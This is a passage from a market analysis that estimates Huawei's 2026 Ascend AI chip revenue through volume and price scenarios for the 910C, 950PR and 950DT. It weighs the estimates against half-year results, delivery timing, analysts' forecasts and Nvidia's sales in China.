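The 950PR could still bring in less than half of the revenue. The Financial Times' sources were describing this year's orders, but 2026 revenue also includes chips ordered in 2025. If the sources meant the number of chips, the 950PR could easily make up most of the orders but less than half of the money, because it is the cheapest of the three.

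### Adding the 910C and the 950DT

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs in 2026. The 950DTs would be worth $3.3 billion at 70,000 yuan each, $5.1 billion at $16,000, and $6.4 billion at the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes.

There is no reliable price for a single 910C, but the 2025 figures allow an estimate. If Huawei earned $7.5 billion from the 800,000 Ascend chips that Epoch AI thinks it made that year, it averaged about $9,400 per chip. Some of these were older, cheaper 910Bs, so the 910C probably cost somewhat more. At $9,400 each, this year's 430,000 would bring in $4.0 billion.

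This method can test whether the expected growth is consistent with the volumes and prices, but not whether the $7.5 billion figure is right.

The scenarios below combine the three chips. All of them include 430,000 910Cs at $9,400, worth $4.0 billion.

| 950PRs delivered | 950DTs delivered | 950PR revenue | 950DT revenue | Total with 910Cs | 950PR's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750,000 at 60,000 yuan | 320,000 at $16,000 | $6.7 billion | $5.1 billion | $15.8 billion | 42% |
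| 750,000 at 50,000 yuan | 320,000 at 70,000 yuan | $5.6 billion | $3.3 billion | $12.9 billion | 43% |
| 750,000 at 60,000 yuan | 100,000 at $16,000 | $6.7 billion | $1.6 billion | $12.3 billion | 54% |
| 525,000 at 80,000 yuan | 100,000 at $16,000 | $6.3 billion | $1.6 billion | $11.9 billion | 53% |
| 525,000 at 60,000 yuan | 100,000 at $16,000 | $4.7 billion | $1.6 billion | $10.3 billion | 45% |
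| 400,000 at 60,000 yuan | 50,000 at $16,000 | $3.6 billion | $0.8 billion | $8.4 billion | 43% |

The third scenario is closest to what the Financial Times reported in May. In this scenario, Huawei fulfils its plan for the 950PR at the price customers were paying that spring, and the 950DT arrives too late in the year to add much. The total is just above $12 billion, most of it from the 950PR.

A higher price can also make up for lower shipments. At 80,000 yuan each, 562,500 chips bring in as much revenue as 750,000 at 60,000 yuan. Huawei could therefore ship a quarter fewer chips than planned and still bring in the same revenue, but only if most customers paid the higher price.

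### What counts as AI chip revenue

Huawei has not published a figure for AI chip revenue or explained how it would calculate one. The $12 billion could cover only chips and cards, or also the servers and SuperPoDs that contain them.

BigGo Finance gave a price of roughly $16,000 for an Atlas 350. At that price, 750,000 cards would bring in the full $12 billion. The match is probably a coincidence, because sales on those terms would leave no revenue for the 910C or the 950DT and would require large customers to pay the single-card price for each one.

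If Huawei sold all its Ascend chips in complete systems, its revenue would be far higher than forecast. Its CloudMatrix 384 system costs about $21,000 for each 910C it contains. At that price per chip, the third scenario's 1.28 million chips would bring in about $27 billion. The same calculation for 2025 gives $17 billion for 800,000 chips, more than twice the reported revenue.

The 2025 average of $9,400 per chip therefore suggests that the sources were mainly counting chips or cards. They may instead have counted whole systems, if Huawei sold far fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks it made. About 350,000 chips in systems priced like the CloudMatrix would have brought in $7.5 billion.

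#### Chips in Huawei's own cloud

Under ordinary accounting rules, a company that installs its own chips in its own data centre has not made a sale. If Huawei puts 10,000 950PRs in its cloud, it gives up 600 million yuan of sales at 60,000 yuan each. It then earns rent from cloud customers over several years, which it may count as cloud revenue. But the chip business may charge the cloud division for the chips, and an internal forecast could include those charges.

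Cottier and Bye estimate that there are 105,000 910Cs in Horinger, equal to about 12% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026, according to Epoch AI's data. At $9,400 each, they would be worth about $1 billion.

The $9,400 average is 2025 revenue divided by all the chips made that year, including those Huawei kept for its own use. The $4.0 billion estimate for the 910C therefore holds if Huawei keeps the same share in 2026. The 950PR estimates are not adjusted for own use. If Huawei kept 12% of the 750,000 chips, revenue at 60,000 yuan each would fall from $6.7 billion to $5.9 billion.

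### How much can Huawei book in 2026?

In the first half of the year, Huawei probably earned most of its AI chip revenue from the 910C. Epoch AI's figures imply that it sold up to 300,000 of them in the first quarter, for about $2.8 billion at the average price. If all 430,000 bring in $4.0 billion over the year, the two versions of the 950 have to bring in the other $8 billion, almost all of it between July and December. Huawei reportedly earned less than that from AI chips in all of 2025.

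The forecast therefore depends on how quickly deliveries increased. If Huawei delivered 25,000 chips in July and increased deliveries by 25,000 each month, instead of delivering a steady 125,000 a month, it would deliver 150,000 in December but only 525,000 in total. About 120,000 would have reached customers by 17 September, which fits Xu's comment that day about the small supply. The remaining 225,000 chips would bring in revenue in 2027.

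Huawei has even less time to deliver the 950DT. To sell 320,000 in the fourth quarter, it would have to deliver about 107,000 a month, nearly the pace it planned for the 950PR. It could have built up stock first, since Epoch AI thought mass production would probably start in the second half of the year. But Chinese HBM production is growing throughout the year, so many of the 320,000 would be finished near the end. The 100,000 in three of the scenarios is an assumption, not an estimate of actual deliveries.

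Large systems can add a further delay. If a contract lets the customer test an installed SuperPoD before accepting it, Huawei may not be able to record the revenue until the customer accepts it. Revenue from a system that arrives in December could then count toward 2027.

### Huawei's half-year results

Huawei's results for January to June cover the months before full-scale deliveries of the 950PR. Revenue rose 9.6% to 467.8 billion yuan, while net profit fell 36% to 23.8 billion, according to *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36 per cent on rising costs* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. Huawei did not break down the revenue by business, saying only that all its businesses had grown.

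AI chips are too small a part of Huawei's business for its total revenue to show much about their sales. Even if the company sold all 430,000 910Cs in those six months, they would account for about 27 billion yuan, or 6% of its revenue. A change in phone sales alone could mask a change of that size. Huawei's smartphone shipments in China rose 19% in the second quarter while the market shrank by 4.3%, according to figures from the market research firm IDC cited by Yicai. Nine-month results would include the first three months of full-scale deliveries, but they still wouldn't show much about AI chip sales unless Huawei reported them separately.

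The balance sheet is more informative. Inventories grew 42% in six months, and Huawei's operations used 39.9 billion yuan in cash, compared with generating 31.2 billion in the same period of 2025. BNN Bloomberg reports that spending on goods and services rose much faster than cash received from sales.

A company preparing to deliver hundreds of thousands of chips in the second half would show this pattern, because it would have to buy memory and pay for wafers months before its customers received anything. But Huawei was also preparing new phones for the autumn, and memory had become more expensive, which would have raised the value of its inventories even if it held the same number of parts. The results are consistent with the forecast but aren't strong evidence for it.

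They also show that higher chip prices may not mean higher profits. Huawei's cost of making its products rose 12.4%, faster than its revenue, and a source close to the company told Yicai that memory prices had hurt profits. If the 950PR's price rose because its parts cost more, Huawei could reach $12 billion in revenue and earn less on each chip than it expected in May.

Huawei said that its half-year results matched its forecasts but that its full-year outlook remained under review because of higher costs and external uncertainty. That outlook covers the whole company, so it is not a warning about AI chips.

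### Does Ascend outsell Nvidia in China?

In September, Xu said that it did. According to ServerNews, Huawei acknowledged that Nvidia's market share in China is hard to measure and relied on data it had obtained itself. The report includes no sales figures, and the claim could refer to the number of chips sold or to revenue.

It is almost certainly true for revenue. Nvidia had begun shipping small batches of the H200 to China by its quarter ending in July, but they brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, ServerNews reports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the following quarter and may deliver $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion of workstation cards, for a total of $4.1 billion to $5.8 billion. Huawei earns $8.4 billion even in the weakest scenario.

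For the same reason, the claim is poor evidence for the $12 billion forecast. Huawei could fall several billion dollars short and still outsell Nvidia in China.

### Market shares and analysts' forecasts

In June, the research firm TrendForce forecast how Chinese and foreign suppliers would divide China's AI server market in 2026. The table gives the shares reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026).

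| Source of the chips | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon | 46% | 56% |
| Chinese internet companies' own designs | 20% | 23% |
| Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers | 34% | 21% |

Huawei would need only 38% of the Chinese suppliers' sales to outsell the foreign companies combined, which supports Xu's claim. Deng does not give Huawei's share, so the forecast cannot confirm Huawei's revenue.

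It does offer a check on Huawei's growth. TrendForce had earlier forecast that China's market for high-end AI chips would grow by more than 60% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If the AI server market also grew by 60%, and Chinese suppliers' share of it rose from 46% to 56%, their sales would grow by about 95%. Huawei's 60% growth would then be below the average for Chinese suppliers, and it would be losing share to Cambricon and other domestic competitors.

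The difference may come from what each forecast measures. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the number of Ascend chips grows by 88%, close to the 95% for Chinese suppliers. Huawei's revenue could grow more slowly than its output because the 950PR, at 60,000 yuan, brings in about $8,900, compared with $9,400 for the average Ascend in 2025. Huawei may also have made a cautious forecast, or expected to deliver fewer chips than Epoch AI expected.

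Huawei should be able to find enough customers. It wrote in its 2025 annual report that internet companies were the main investors in computing infrastructure, and promised to adapt its products and organization to them. ByteDance alone planned to spend 40 billion yuan, or about $6 billion, on Ascend chips. That is half of the forecast and more than the $4.5 billion by which Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow. If ByteDance received everything it planned to buy in 2026, Huawei could reach $12 billion even if its other customers spent a fifth less than in 2025.

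Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of China's AI GPU market to fall to about 8% in the coming years, from 66% in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. Morgan Stanley thinks the domestic AI chip market could reach $67 billion by 2030. If that covers the same sales as its $21 billion estimate for 2026, the market would grow by about a third a year, much more slowly than Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow in 2026.

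No analyst appears to have published a revised estimate of Huawei's 2026 AI chip revenue since May. The two main developments since then are a rise in the 950PR's price to more than 80,000 yuan, which raises the estimate, and a slow start to deliveries, which lowers it. With 525,000 chips at the October price, the two effects nearly cancel out and the total is $11.9 billion. If most customers paid the spring price instead, the total is about $10.3 billion.
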